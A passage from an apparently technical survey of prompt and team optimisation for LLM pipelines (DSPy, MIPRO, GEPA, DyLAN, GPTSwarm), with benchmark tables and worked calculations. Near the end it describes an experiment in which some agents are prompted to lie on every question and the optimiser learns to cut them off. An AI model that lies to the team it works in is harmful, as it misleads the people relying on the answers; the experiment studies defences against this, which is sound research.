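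The second stage chooses which demonstrations to use. `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` builds several random sets, scores the whole program with each and keeps the best one. It doesn't measure how much each module contributed to the score. In the 2023 experiments, the search took about 10 to 20 trials over 150 to 300 examples, or between 1,500 and 6,000 runs of the program, and finished within minutes or tens of minutes. The compiler can also use the demonstrations as training data to fine-tune a small model for each module.

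The third stage changes the program. Khattab and colleagues tried only one such change, the *ensemble*, which runs several compiled copies in parallel and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Every query then takes several times as much compute.

### The 2023 case studies

In the first study, Khattab and colleagues took 200 training and 300 development questions from GSM8K and kept the roughly 1,300 official test questions for a final check. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a program with a single `ChainOfThought` module.

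| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5, development | GPT-3.5, test | Llama2-13b-chat, development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (uncompiled) | 50.0 | Not reported | 26.7 |
| Random questions with answers | 63.0 | Not reported | 27.3 |
| Random questions with human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 72.4 | 34.3 |
| Bootstrapped | 80.3 | 72.9 | 43.3 |
| Bootstrapped, with an ensemble | 88.3 | 81.6 | 43.7 |

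With GPT-3.5, bootstrapped reasoning did about as well as the human reasoning in the dataset, so bootstrapping mainly saved labour. Llama2, a weaker model, did better with the bootstrapped reasoning but gained almost nothing from the ensemble. A simpler program with no reasoning field went from 24.0% to 64.7% on GPT-3.5 after two rounds of bootstrapping, helped by demonstrations that included reasoning in the answer field.

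The development scores are about seven points higher than the test scores, probably because the test questions were harder. The random search could also have caused a gap, since it selected demonstrations by their score on those same 300 development questions, but the program with human-written reasoning involved no such search and still dropped by 6.2 points.

The second study used HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The best program writes a search query, retrieves three passages, writes a second query based on them, retrieves three more and answers. With GPT-3.5 and random question-and-answer pairs as demonstrations, it got 36.9% of the development questions exactly right. Bootstrapping raised this to 48.7%, and an ensemble to 54.7%. The test scores were 31.2%, 39.6% and 45.6%, the last of these on half of the test set to save money.

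Bootstrapping also improved the search queries, although nobody had labelled any query as good or bad. The program found both required articles for 38.3% of the development questions before bootstrapping and 47.0% after it. A `ReAct` agent on GPT-3.5 needed two rounds of bootstrapping to beat an expert's demonstrations. It scored 33.0% with the expert's demonstrations, 31.0% after one round and 39.0% after two.

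### MIPRO: choosing instructions and demonstrations together

The 2023 teleprompters chose demonstrations but could not tune the instructions of a pipeline with several prompts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added instruction tuning in MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction Proposal Optimizer), which is now part of DSPy.

MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. A language model, the proposer, then writes several candidate instructions for each module from a summary of the dataset, a summary of the program and some of the bootstrapped demonstrations. Finally, a search picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations per module. Ten instructions and ten demonstration sets for each of three modules would give $10^6$ combinations, so the search has to estimate from a small number of trials which choices matter.

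It does this with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a form of Bayesian optimisation. The estimator splits the trials so far into a high-scoring group and the rest, and favours options $x$ for which the ratio

$$\frac{\ell(x)}{g(x)}$$

is large, where $\ell(x)$ is roughly how often $x$ appears in the high-scoring group and $g(x)$ how often it appears in the rest. Take 20 trials with 5 in the high-scoring group. If the solver's second instruction appears in 3 of those 5 and in 3 of the other 15, its ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the next trial will probably use it. If one of the checker's instructions appears in 1 of the 5 and 3 of the 15, its ratio is 1, so there is no sign yet that it helps or hurts. The version in MIPRO also takes combinations of options into account.

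Each trial uses only a small random batch of training examples. MIPRO periodically takes the combination with the best average score across these batches and evaluates it on the full training set. It returns the combination that scores highest on the full set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time, which was slower and no more effective. Another method extended OPRO to pipelines by giving the proposer each module's past instructions with the whole program's score, as if that score measured the module alone.

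They tested the methods on seven tasks, with Llama-3-8B as the base model, GPT-3.5 as the proposer in most experiments, and five runs per method. The table shows the best test score in each group of methods.

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | MIPRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
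| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (naming a flower from measurements) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a spelling mistake in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease (diagnosis) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO has the highest average on five tasks, though its 0.2-point lead on HotPotQA is not significant. Most of the improvement came from demonstrations. The main exception was HotPotQA Conditional, where the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place, and a few examples can't cover all the rules. Even on this task, the optimiser started from a hand-written prompt that stated the rules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers have limited ability to work out complex rules on their own.

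The budget was 20 to 50 full passes over the training set, depending on the task. With 500 training examples, that is 10,000 to 25,000 runs of the program.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts after reading the traces

MIPRO's search learns from a trial only through its score. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also uses the text that the pipeline produced along the way. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that starts from a pool containing only the original program:

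1. Pick a program from the pool.
2. Pick the module to improve, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the program on a small batch of training examples and collect the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Give all this to a language model, along with the module's current prompt, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If it scores higher, run it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

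When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the program with the best average on the validation set.

On the pencil problem, the trace would show that the checker found 13 and the summariser still printed 3. When rewriting the summariser's prompt, the language model could add a rule that the checker's number takes precedence. Credit assignment here depends on whether the language model can identify the faulty step.

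In step 1, GEPA sometimes picks a program that doesn't have the best average, because always picking the best one would soon leave the search stuck on variations of it. Suppose program A gets validation questions 1, 2 and 3 right, program B gets 3 and 4, and program C gets only 1. GEPA drops C, because A gets question 1 right too, as well as two others. It keeps B, the only program that gets question 4 right. It then picks A or B at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score, so A has a probability of 3/5 and B 2/5. In a test on four tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best program.

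Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Task | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
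| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

The GEPA runs for this table cost $86 in total, and the MIPROv2 runs cost $76. On Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.85 and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, averaged 48.91. GEPA used an average of 3,936 program runs per task, ranging from 1,839 to 7,051, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning scored higher on AIME, 38 to 32.

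Part of GEPA's advantage may come from its feedback. For HotpotQA, a function written for the task lists the documents the pipeline still has to find at each stage. This is close to labelling the intermediate steps, and the credit-assignment problem arises because those labels are missing.

### Independent tests

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six tasks and confirmed that it helps. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 50.20 to 61.14, while MIPROv2 reached 56.85. A much simpler method in the style of APE, which proposes prompts from random examples and keeps the best one, also averaged 61.14, with 55% fewer program runs.

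Although the two methods tie on average, GEPA was ahead by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, and the simple method was ahead on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The tie also depends on a second attempt at HoVer. The simple method's first attempt used 620 program runs and scored only 45.67, so Chen reported one that used 7,068 and scored 54.67. With the first result, the simple method's average would have been 59.64. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison can't settle which method is better, but it suggests that much of GEPA's gain comes from proposing many prompts and testing them.

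In everyday applications, the gains have been uneven and hard to measure. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, applied DSPy to five practical tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. A prompt for choosing which agent should speak next improved from 85.7% to 90.5%, a difference of one conversation in a test set of 21. Code generation rose from 87.5% to 90% with MIPROv2's instruction in a plain template, but fell to 83% in a DSPy-style template. The largest reported gain, from 46.2% to 64.0%, was in finding contradictions in prompts, on a test set of 13 examples. MIPROv2 added about ten points of that gain, and the rest came from first replacing the original prompt with a simpler one that scored 53.8%.

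Optimisation can also lower scores, especially when there is little data. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on four single-call tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 training questions each. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain prompt. Bootstrapped demonstrations in the style of DSPy changed the scores by −0.5, +1.8, −3.8 and +0.2 points. All six methods helped on one task, which required a structured output that the model could produce but didn't by default. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA with 30 training examples lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 34.0%, while a ready-made step-by-step prompt scored 70.0%.

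The starting prompt matters more for some optimisers than for others. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival to GEPA, started every method from the same deliberately weak prompt. Bootstrapped demonstrations averaged 29.65%, slightly below the unchanged prompt's 31.12%, because examples can't help much when the instruction is misleading. GEPA, which can rewrite the instruction, averaged 70.91%.

Strong reasoning models can still gain from better formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 maths problems. The new prompt instructed the model to output only the boxed answer after its reasoning, which also cut the average response time by 30%. This agrees with Yang and Li's finding about format.

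There is less evidence on pipelines with several agents. *MAS-PromptBench* extended GEPA to multi-agent systems and tested it on nine tasks. Single agents gained 4.2 points on average, while the average changes for the four multi-agent arrangements ranged from −0.5 to 2.3 points. Individual results ranged from a gain of 24 points for a chain of agents that call tools to a loss of 16 for agents that solve maths problems separately and vote. The average change also fell as teams grew, from a gain of 2.4 points with two agents to a loss of 2.1 with ten. Small test sets may partly explain the extreme values. All the scores on the tool-calling benchmark are multiples of four, which suggests that it had 25 test tasks and that the 24-point gain came from solving six more of them.

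Zhang, Wang and colleagues also questioned whether prompts need joint tuning. They tried every pairing of ten prompts for a first agent with ten for a second, on three tasks and two base models, and found no significant interaction. The best pair scored at most 3.3 points higher than the pair formed by choosing each prompt separately. If this held generally, an optimiser could tune the modules one by one. But each agent's prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so there was little effect of any kind to detect. The pipelines also had only two agents and no feedback loops, and the researchers expect more interaction in longer or cyclic ones.

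### What the person still writes

Before a compiler runs, a developer chooses the modules, their order and the tools, names the fields, writes the metric and collects the training questions. GEPA works best when the developer also writes a function that produces useful feedback.

These choices limit what compiling can achieve. In the 2023 HotPotQA study, a simpler program searched once, using the original question as its query. Bootstrapping raised its development accuracy with GPT-3.5 from 36.4% to 42.3%, but the program still found both articles for 36.0% of the questions, because its prompts did not affect the search. The two-search program did better because a person had written a second search into it.

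Small hints from a person can also help. When Lemos and colleagues added a tip and some constraints to MIPROv2's instructions for the contradiction task, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 76.9%, though this was measured on the same 13 examples.

In the maths example, DSPy could tune all three prompts and run several copies of the team. It would still pass the solver's raw working to the summariser every time, because the developer wrote that connection into `forward`.

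## Selecting agents by their contribution: DyLAN

DyLAN (Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network) automates the choice of which agents are on the team and which of them read one another's messages, both of which DSPy leaves to the developer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, start from a pool of candidate agents with ready-made roles. At design time, the candidates work through some trial questions together and rate one another's answers, and the agents with the best scores form the team. At run time, the team discusses each question, and a ranking model drops the weaker members during the discussion. The trial uses the run-time procedure, so this section describes that procedure first.

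### A conversation in layers

DyLAN treats each round of a conversation as one layer of a network. The node $v_{t,i}$ is agent $i$ in round $t$, and an edge from $v_{t-1,i}$ to $v_{t,j}$ means that agent $j$ receives agent $i$'s answer from round $t-1$ as input in round $t$. Edges join only adjacent layers, so an agent receives answers only from the previous round.

Feedback from the checker to the solver no longer makes a loop, because the solver in round 1 and the solver in round 3 are different nodes.

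On a multiple-choice question, a team of four agents works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads all the answers, in shuffled order because a model may favour certain positions in a list, and gives an updated answer.
3. The ranker, an extra call to the base model, reads the new answers and picks the best two. Only the agents that wrote them go on.
4. The remaining two answer again, for at most two more rounds.

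If more than two thirds of the agents in a layer agree after any round, the system stops and returns the most common answer.

A full run takes 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 13 calls, which is the number Liu and colleagues report without early stopping. With early stopping, DyLAN averaged 4.39 calls on MMLU, so most questions must have ended in the first round, before any agent had read another's answer. On those questions, DyLAN was a majority vote among four roles. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it averaged 7.15 calls.

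Removing the ranker lowered accuracy on MATH from 35.7% to 33.8%. Early stopping made little difference to accuracy (70.5% with it and 70.1% without it on MMLU), and it saved 66% of the calls on MMLU. It saves less when answers are long, because two correct programs, for example, rarely have the same text. For code, DyLAN counts two answers as the same if their BLEU score, a measure of overlapping wording, is at least 0.9, and early stopping saved only 11% of the calls.

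### The two-thirds rule

The threshold comes from research on computer networks. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, run copies of a service on $n$ machines, of which up to $p$ may fail in any way at all, including by sending false replies. The system can't wait for more than $n-p$ replies, because the faulty machines may never answer. But the silent machines may only be slow, in which case all $p$ faulty ones are among those that replied. The correct replies must still outnumber the false ones, so

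$$(n-p)-p>p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge 3p+1.$$

With four agents, $p$ is 1, so three must agree and one may dissent. Liu and colleagues chose teams of four for this reason.

The proof doesn't apply to language models. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and suggest running different software on each to make that true. They also require the service to be deterministic, so that all non-faulty copies give the same reply. DyLAN's agents produce varying text and share one base model, so a question that misleads one of them may well mislead three.

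*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports on groups of 4, 8 and 16 Qwen3-based agents that tried to agree on a single number. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often even when no agent was faulty, and adding one disruptive agent made the success rate collapse.

### Passing credit backwards

To collect ratings, DyLAN adds one sentence to each agent's prompt, asking for a score from 1 to 5 for every answer the agent has just read. The system divides each agent's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If $w_{t-1,i,j}$ is the share that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$'s answer from the previous round, the contribution of agent $i$ in that round is

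$$I_{t-1,i}=\sum_{j}I_{t,j}\,w_{t-1,i,j}.$$

In words, an agent's contribution is the sum of its successors' contributions, each multiplied by the successor's rating of it.

The calculation needs starting values for the last layer. On reasoning and decision-making tasks, the agents whose final answers agree split a total of 1 equally and the others get 0. On coding tasks, the agents whose final programs have no syntax errors split the total.

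Suppose three solvers, A, B and C, answer a word problem in round 1. Two checkers read the answers in round 2 and reach the same result, so each checker starts with a contribution score of 0.5.

| Checker | Contribution | Scores for A, B, C | Shares for A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1, 3, 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |

$$\begin{aligned}I_A&=0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.35\\I_B&=0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.45\\I_C&=0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.2=0.20\end{aligned}$$

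The three values add up to 1, as they do in every layer. An agent's *Agent Importance Score* is the sum of its contributions over all rounds, averaged over the trial questions. An agent that the ranker drops early contributes nothing in later rounds, so the score also depends on the ranker's choices. If the designer wanted two solvers, DyLAN would keep B and A.

DyLAN's selection method needs no answer key and scores every candidate in one trial run. Liu and colleagues cut the candidates from 7 to 4 for each subject on MMLU, from 12 to 8 for writing and reviewing code, and from 8 to 4 for each type of page in a simulated online shop.

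### Results on GPT-3.5

The original experiments used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. The code benchmark is HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems with tests. WebShop gives an agent a customer's request and rewards it for how well the item it buys matches the request. The table compares DyLAN with LATS, a tree search over one agent's attempts, BOLAA, a multi-agent system, and LLM Debate, in which agents revise their answers after reading one another's. The average number of calls per task is in brackets.

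| Task | Single agent | Strongest rival | DyLAN, all candidates | DyLAN, selected team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (% solved) | 73.2 (1) | LATS 81.1 (48) | 76.2 (23.04) | 82.9 (16.85) |
| WebShop (reward) | 50.6 (14.52) | BOLAA 66.0 (32.40) | 53.0 | 68.3 (24.85) |
| MMLU (% correct) | 66.4 (1) | LLM Debate 69.3 (12) | 69.5 (8.30) | 70.5 (4.39) |
| MATH (% correct) | 31.6 (1) | LLM Debate 32.4 (8) | 35.7 (7.15) | No selection |

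The call counts exclude the trial run. DyLAN solved three more HumanEval problems than LATS. In WebShop, it made fully successful purchases in 42% of 50 shopping tasks, against 40% for BOLAA, a difference of one task.

Selecting a team accounts for most of the gain on the coding and shopping tasks, but for only 1.0 of the 4.1 points gained on MMLU. The "up to 25.0%" in the abstract refers to college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of MMLU's test questions, and the scores for this subject are all multiples of five, which suggests that it had about 20 questions and that the gain was five more correct answers. Selection added 10.1 points on average in the five subjects they report in detail, so it must have added little or nothing in most of the other 52.

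Team size also mattered. On HumanEval, Liu and colleagues tried five combinations of code writers and reviewers. The best, with four of each, scored the published 82.9%, and the others scored between 75.6% and 81.1%. On MATH, using experts in different branches of mathematics did not significantly improve results in early trials, so all four agents had the same prompt.

DyLAN's improvement was smaller with a stronger base model. With GPT-4 and a team selected using GPT-3.5, it solved 92.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 88.4% for a single GPT-4 call.

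Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, reran DyLAN on ten benchmarks with two newer open models. On Llama-3.3-70B, DyLAN averaged 62.0%, against 58.9% for a single call and 61.1% for a single call with a request to reason step by step. On Qwen-2.5-72B, it averaged 61.5%, against 62.1% for a single call and 63.8% for asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer. On HumanEval, DyLAN scored lower than a single call with both models (82.9% against 85.4% with Llama, and 79.9% against 88.4% with Qwen).

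Huang and colleagues class DyLAN as a method with predefined roles and no optimisation stage, so they probably tested only its run-time stage. The comparison is therefore evidence against the discussion procedure, but it doesn't show whether team selection would help on these models. They also found that answers in the wrong format caused some of DyLAN's failures.

### The case against untested roles

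Other methods have a language model invent roles for each task. Liu and colleagues object that describing an agent as having an ability doesn't guarantee that it has it. Telling an agent that it is a doctor may not improve its answers on medicine, and the only way to find out is to test it. They therefore propose keeping or dropping each role based on what the agent does in a trial.

To test this, they asked GPT-4 to pick teams from the role descriptions alone, as a stand-in for human judgement:

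| Team | Five MMLU subjects (%) | HumanEval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Random selection | 64.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, from the descriptions | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Agent Importance Score | 73.6 | 82.9 |

GPT-4 did worse than random selection at choosing agents for high-school statistics and clinical knowledge. For code, it did not choose the unit tester or the syntax checker, the two candidates that can run tools, while the importance score always kept agents with tools. Scoring agents on only 10% of the questions gave 72.2% and 82.3%.

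The trial questions came from the same test set as the final evaluation. The method doesn't use the answers, so this is less of a problem than tuning on the test set, but the results from the 1% and 10% samples better indicate how it would do on new questions. With 1% of the questions it scored 68.9% and 79.3%, still higher than GPT-4's choices.

Some of the selections are odd. The doctor had its highest importance score in high-school computer science, and the best team for college mathematics contained a lawyer and an economist. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that human expectations about roles are unreliable. They may be right, but a noisy score would produce the same pattern.

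GPT-4 wrote seven of DyLAN's eight candidate roles for WebShop and several of its code reviewers. DyLAN's advantage over systems that generate a team and use it straight away is that it tries the candidates out first. It can't add a role that isn't in the pool, and Liu and colleagues admit that it does badly when most of the candidates don't suit the task.

### Agreement and correctness

The Agent Importance Score is computed without an answer key, using only agreement between agents and the agents' own ratings. Suppose three of the four agents in the last round answer the pencil problem with 3 and one correctly answers 13. The three each start with a third of the credit, and the correct agent starts with none. If the three also gave high ratings to earlier answers like their own, most of the credit goes to whichever agent first made the mistake.

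To check the score, Liu and colleagues compared it with the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it joins a team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join. Suppose the solver alone gets 70 problems right out of 100, the checker alone gets 60, and the two together get 81. The solver adds 70 when it joins first and 21 when it joins second, so its value is 45.5. The checker's value is 35.5, and the two values add up to the team's 81. Unlike the importance score, the Shapley value requires an answer key and a run of every possible team, or 127 teams for seven agents.

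The comparison used three random teams of three agents. When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the importance score was closer to the Shapley value than an equal split of the credit was (a divergence of 0.00023 against 0.00036, where 0 is a perfect match). When no role matched, it was slightly further away (0.00035 against 0.00033). All these divergences are tiny, so the agents' true contributions were close to equal and the score had little difference to detect. This is weak evidence for a method that ranks agents by that score.

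Later research gives more reason to doubt agreement as a sign of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every setting, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1's answers also agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate.

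Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. The overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

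*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues the opposite, that a consensus can pick out good answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning steps. It uses panels of independently trained models and attributes the benefit to their less correlated errors. DyLAN's agents differ only in their role prompts and tools, so they are much less independent.

Peer ratings may be more informative than agreement alone. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents marked one another's work, and their marks closely matched accuracy measured against the labels on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The marks also depended on whether raters could see who had written an answer, the order of the answers and how harsh the rater was. DyLAN reduces the effects of order and harshness by shuffling the answers and converting each agent's marks into shares of their total.

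### Later measures of contribution

DyLAN's shares are never negative, so an agent that made the team worse still receives some credit. Shapley values can be negative, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses this to penalise harmful agents in training. An agent that only repeats another's work gets a value close to zero.

Such values are hard to compute for a real team. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) uses them only when the agents don't communicate, and otherwise has a language-model judge estimate each agent's contribution from the dialogue. *HiveMind* (2025) uses the one-way flow of messages through a workflow to speed up the calculation, then uses the results to help choose which agents' prompts to improve. This is one way to address the credit-assignment problem that DSPy's optimisers face.

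Rerunning a team without one of its agents has another flaw, which *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses. Removing the checker changes the summariser's input, so the score may fall partly because that input is unfamiliar to the summariser. The resulting bias is at most the shift in what later agents see multiplied by the range of the reward. It is zero for an agent whose messages no other agent reads.

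Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, assign credit without rerunning the agents in different teams. A language model traces each scored part of the final output back through the messages to the agents that supplied it, and Shapley's rule divides the credit among them. With a three-agent medical question-answering team, this took 85.7% fewer calls than running every possible team and ranked the agents in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.81). The method has limits in larger workflows, where an agent that supplies little of the content can still do great damage when it fails.

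More discussion doesn't always help agents judge their own team. In *POIROT* (2026), agents try to work out which of them caused a failure. Having each agent first assess its own work raised accuracy by 8.6 points on average, but then sharing the self-assessments lowered it by 12.9.

*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a more recent method in DyLAN's line that still relies on agreement. SAGE scores each agent by how many others share its answer and by whether it reaches the same answer again from the first part of its own reasoning. After a round of peer review, the other agents work the top agent's general approach into their own role prompts. With Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, SAGE averaged 75.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a single call. The benefit was uneven on larger models, and with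 Qwen2.5-32B the team did worse than a single call on graduate-level science. Quamar and colleagues warn that collaboration can reinforce errors that the underlying models share, and recommend validating the answers independently before using them for consequential decisions.

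## Learning the communication graph: GPTSwarm and its successors

DyLAN uses peer ratings to choose a team, but the chosen agents all read one another's messages. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns the individual links between agents from scored answers. It runs many randomly drawn versions of a team and raises the probability of the links that appear in the successful ones.

### Operations, agents and swarms

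A node in GPTSwarm is a single operation, such as calling the base model, searching the web or running code. An agent is a small graph of nodes that together do one job, and a swarm is a composite graph of several agents. The checker in the maths team might have three nodes: one lists the calculations in the solver's working, one runs them on the calculator and one writes the report. The solver and the summariser could each be a single node.

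The links inside each agent stay as the developer drew them, and the optimiser works only on links between nodes of different agents. The example has 14 of these possible links, counting both directions. The optimiser decides separately whether the solver's working goes to the node that lists the calculations and whether it goes straight to the node that writes the report. The finished graph can't contain a loop.

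### Learning which links to keep

Fourteen candidate links allow up to $2^{14}=16{,}384$ combinations, too many to test one by one. GPTSwarm instead gives every candidate link a probability and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several graphs at random. For each graph, go through the candidate links in order, skip any link that would close a loop, and include each of the others with its current probability.
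2. Run each graph on a task and score the answer. The score is the graph's *utility*.
3. Raise the probabilities of links that went with high utility and lower the others.

The order of the list matters in the first step. If solver-to-checker comes before checker-to-solver and both have probability 0.5, the second link appears in at most a quarter of the graphs, because the first link often blocks it.

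The third step uses REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method from reinforcement learning. It needs only the final score, so the tools and the base model can remain black boxes. With $M$ sampled graphs $G_1,\dots,G_M$ and measured utilities $\hat u(G_i)$, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u(G)]\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat u(G_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(G_i).$$

Here $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing graph $G_i$, and $\theta$ holds one number per candidate link. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes $G_i$ more likely. Multiplying by the utility gives successful graphs more weight.

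In their MMLU experiments, Zhuge and colleagues update the *logit* of each link's probability, $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ when the link is present and $-p$ when it is absent. For a link with $p=0.5$ and four sampled graphs, the gradient is therefore $0.5$ for each graph that contains the link and $-0.5$ for each graph that doesn't.

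| Graph | Link | Utility | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Present | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Present | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Absent | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Absent | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The products add up to 0.5, so the estimate is $0.5/4=0.125$. With a learning rate of 0.4, the logit moves from 0 to $0.4\times0.125=0.05$, and the new probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.05}}\approx0.512.$$

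The main text of *GPTSwarm* defines $\theta$ as the probability itself, which would make the gradients 2 and −2, the estimate 0.5 and the new probability 0.70. The experiments replace the plain update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size, so it would take the logit to 0.4 and the probability to about 0.60.

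Four runs are weak evidence. If the link had no effect and every graph succeeded 75% of the time, the estimate would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a value of 0.125 could easily be chance. The estimate can also be positive when the runs contain no evidence about the link. If all four graphs succeed and three of them happen to include the link, the estimate is 0.25 only because the link was sampled more often. In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues subtract 0.4 from every utility to reduce this kind of noise, which would lower the 0.25 to 0.15.

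### Improving the prompts in the nodes

GPTSwarm also optimises prompts, using a separate procedure. After each run, it records every node's inputs and outputs. An improver, which can be an existing method such as OPRO, then writes a new prompt for each node based on this history, the node's current prompt and a short description of its job. In the paper's example, "generate Python code" becomes "generate Python code and pay attention to data types". GPTSwarm updates each node's prompt as if all the others were fixed.

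In the experiments, the improver added worked examples without changing the instructions, much as DSPy's bootstrapping does. For HumanEval, the swarm was a single agent that wrote a program, ran the tests given in the problem and tried again if they failed. Every four problems, the improver selected up to four examples from earlier successes and compared them with the existing ones on the node's ten latest inputs. Accuracy rose from 76% to 88%.

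### The 2024 experiments

Zhuge and colleagues tested link learning on teams with equal numbers of honest and lying agents, from one to seven of each. All the agents ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and the liars' prompts began "Answer a lie to the following question". Each team chose its answer by majority vote, with no further model call that could correct the liars.

The optimiser ran for 200 rounds of four graphs, each on one MMLU question, and removed any agent left without links. The trained teams recovered to about the accuracy of one honest agent. With three agents of each kind, the three methods scored as follows on 153 held-out questions:

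| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens to optimise | Tokens to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate among all six agents | 57.5 | None | 2.2 million |
| DyLAN | 83.7 | 7.3 million | 0.92 million |
| GPTSwarm | 83.0 | 0.42 million | 0.14 million |

DyLAN and GPTSwarm differed by the equivalent of one question, but DyLAN used about 17 times as many tokens for optimisation. The lying agents were probably easy to find because they lied on every question. An agent that is wrong only on some topics would show up less clearly in the scores.

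A team of honest agents with identical prompts can't do much better than a single agent, so Zhuge and colleagues also trained teams of seven with randomly assigned roles, such as botanist and sommelier. These teams beat the single agent by 2.1 ± 1.1 points over five training runs.

The larger test of link learning used five-by-five Mini Crosswords. The swarm combined three known agent designs: Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions, Reflexion, which revises a solution after criticism, and a chain of three reasoning steps. Training took ten rounds of 20 graphs on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with every link starting at a probability of 10%. The score is the percentage of words filled in correctly, with its standard error.

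| Swarm | Words correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Three separate agents, best answer for each puzzle | 32.0 ± 4.2 |
| Random links, each with probability 10% | 46.5 ± 5.1 |
| Random links, each with probability 12.5% | 51.0 ± 5.5 |
| Learned links | 57.5 ± 2.8 |
| Learned links, then added demonstrations | 66.8 ± 0.6 |

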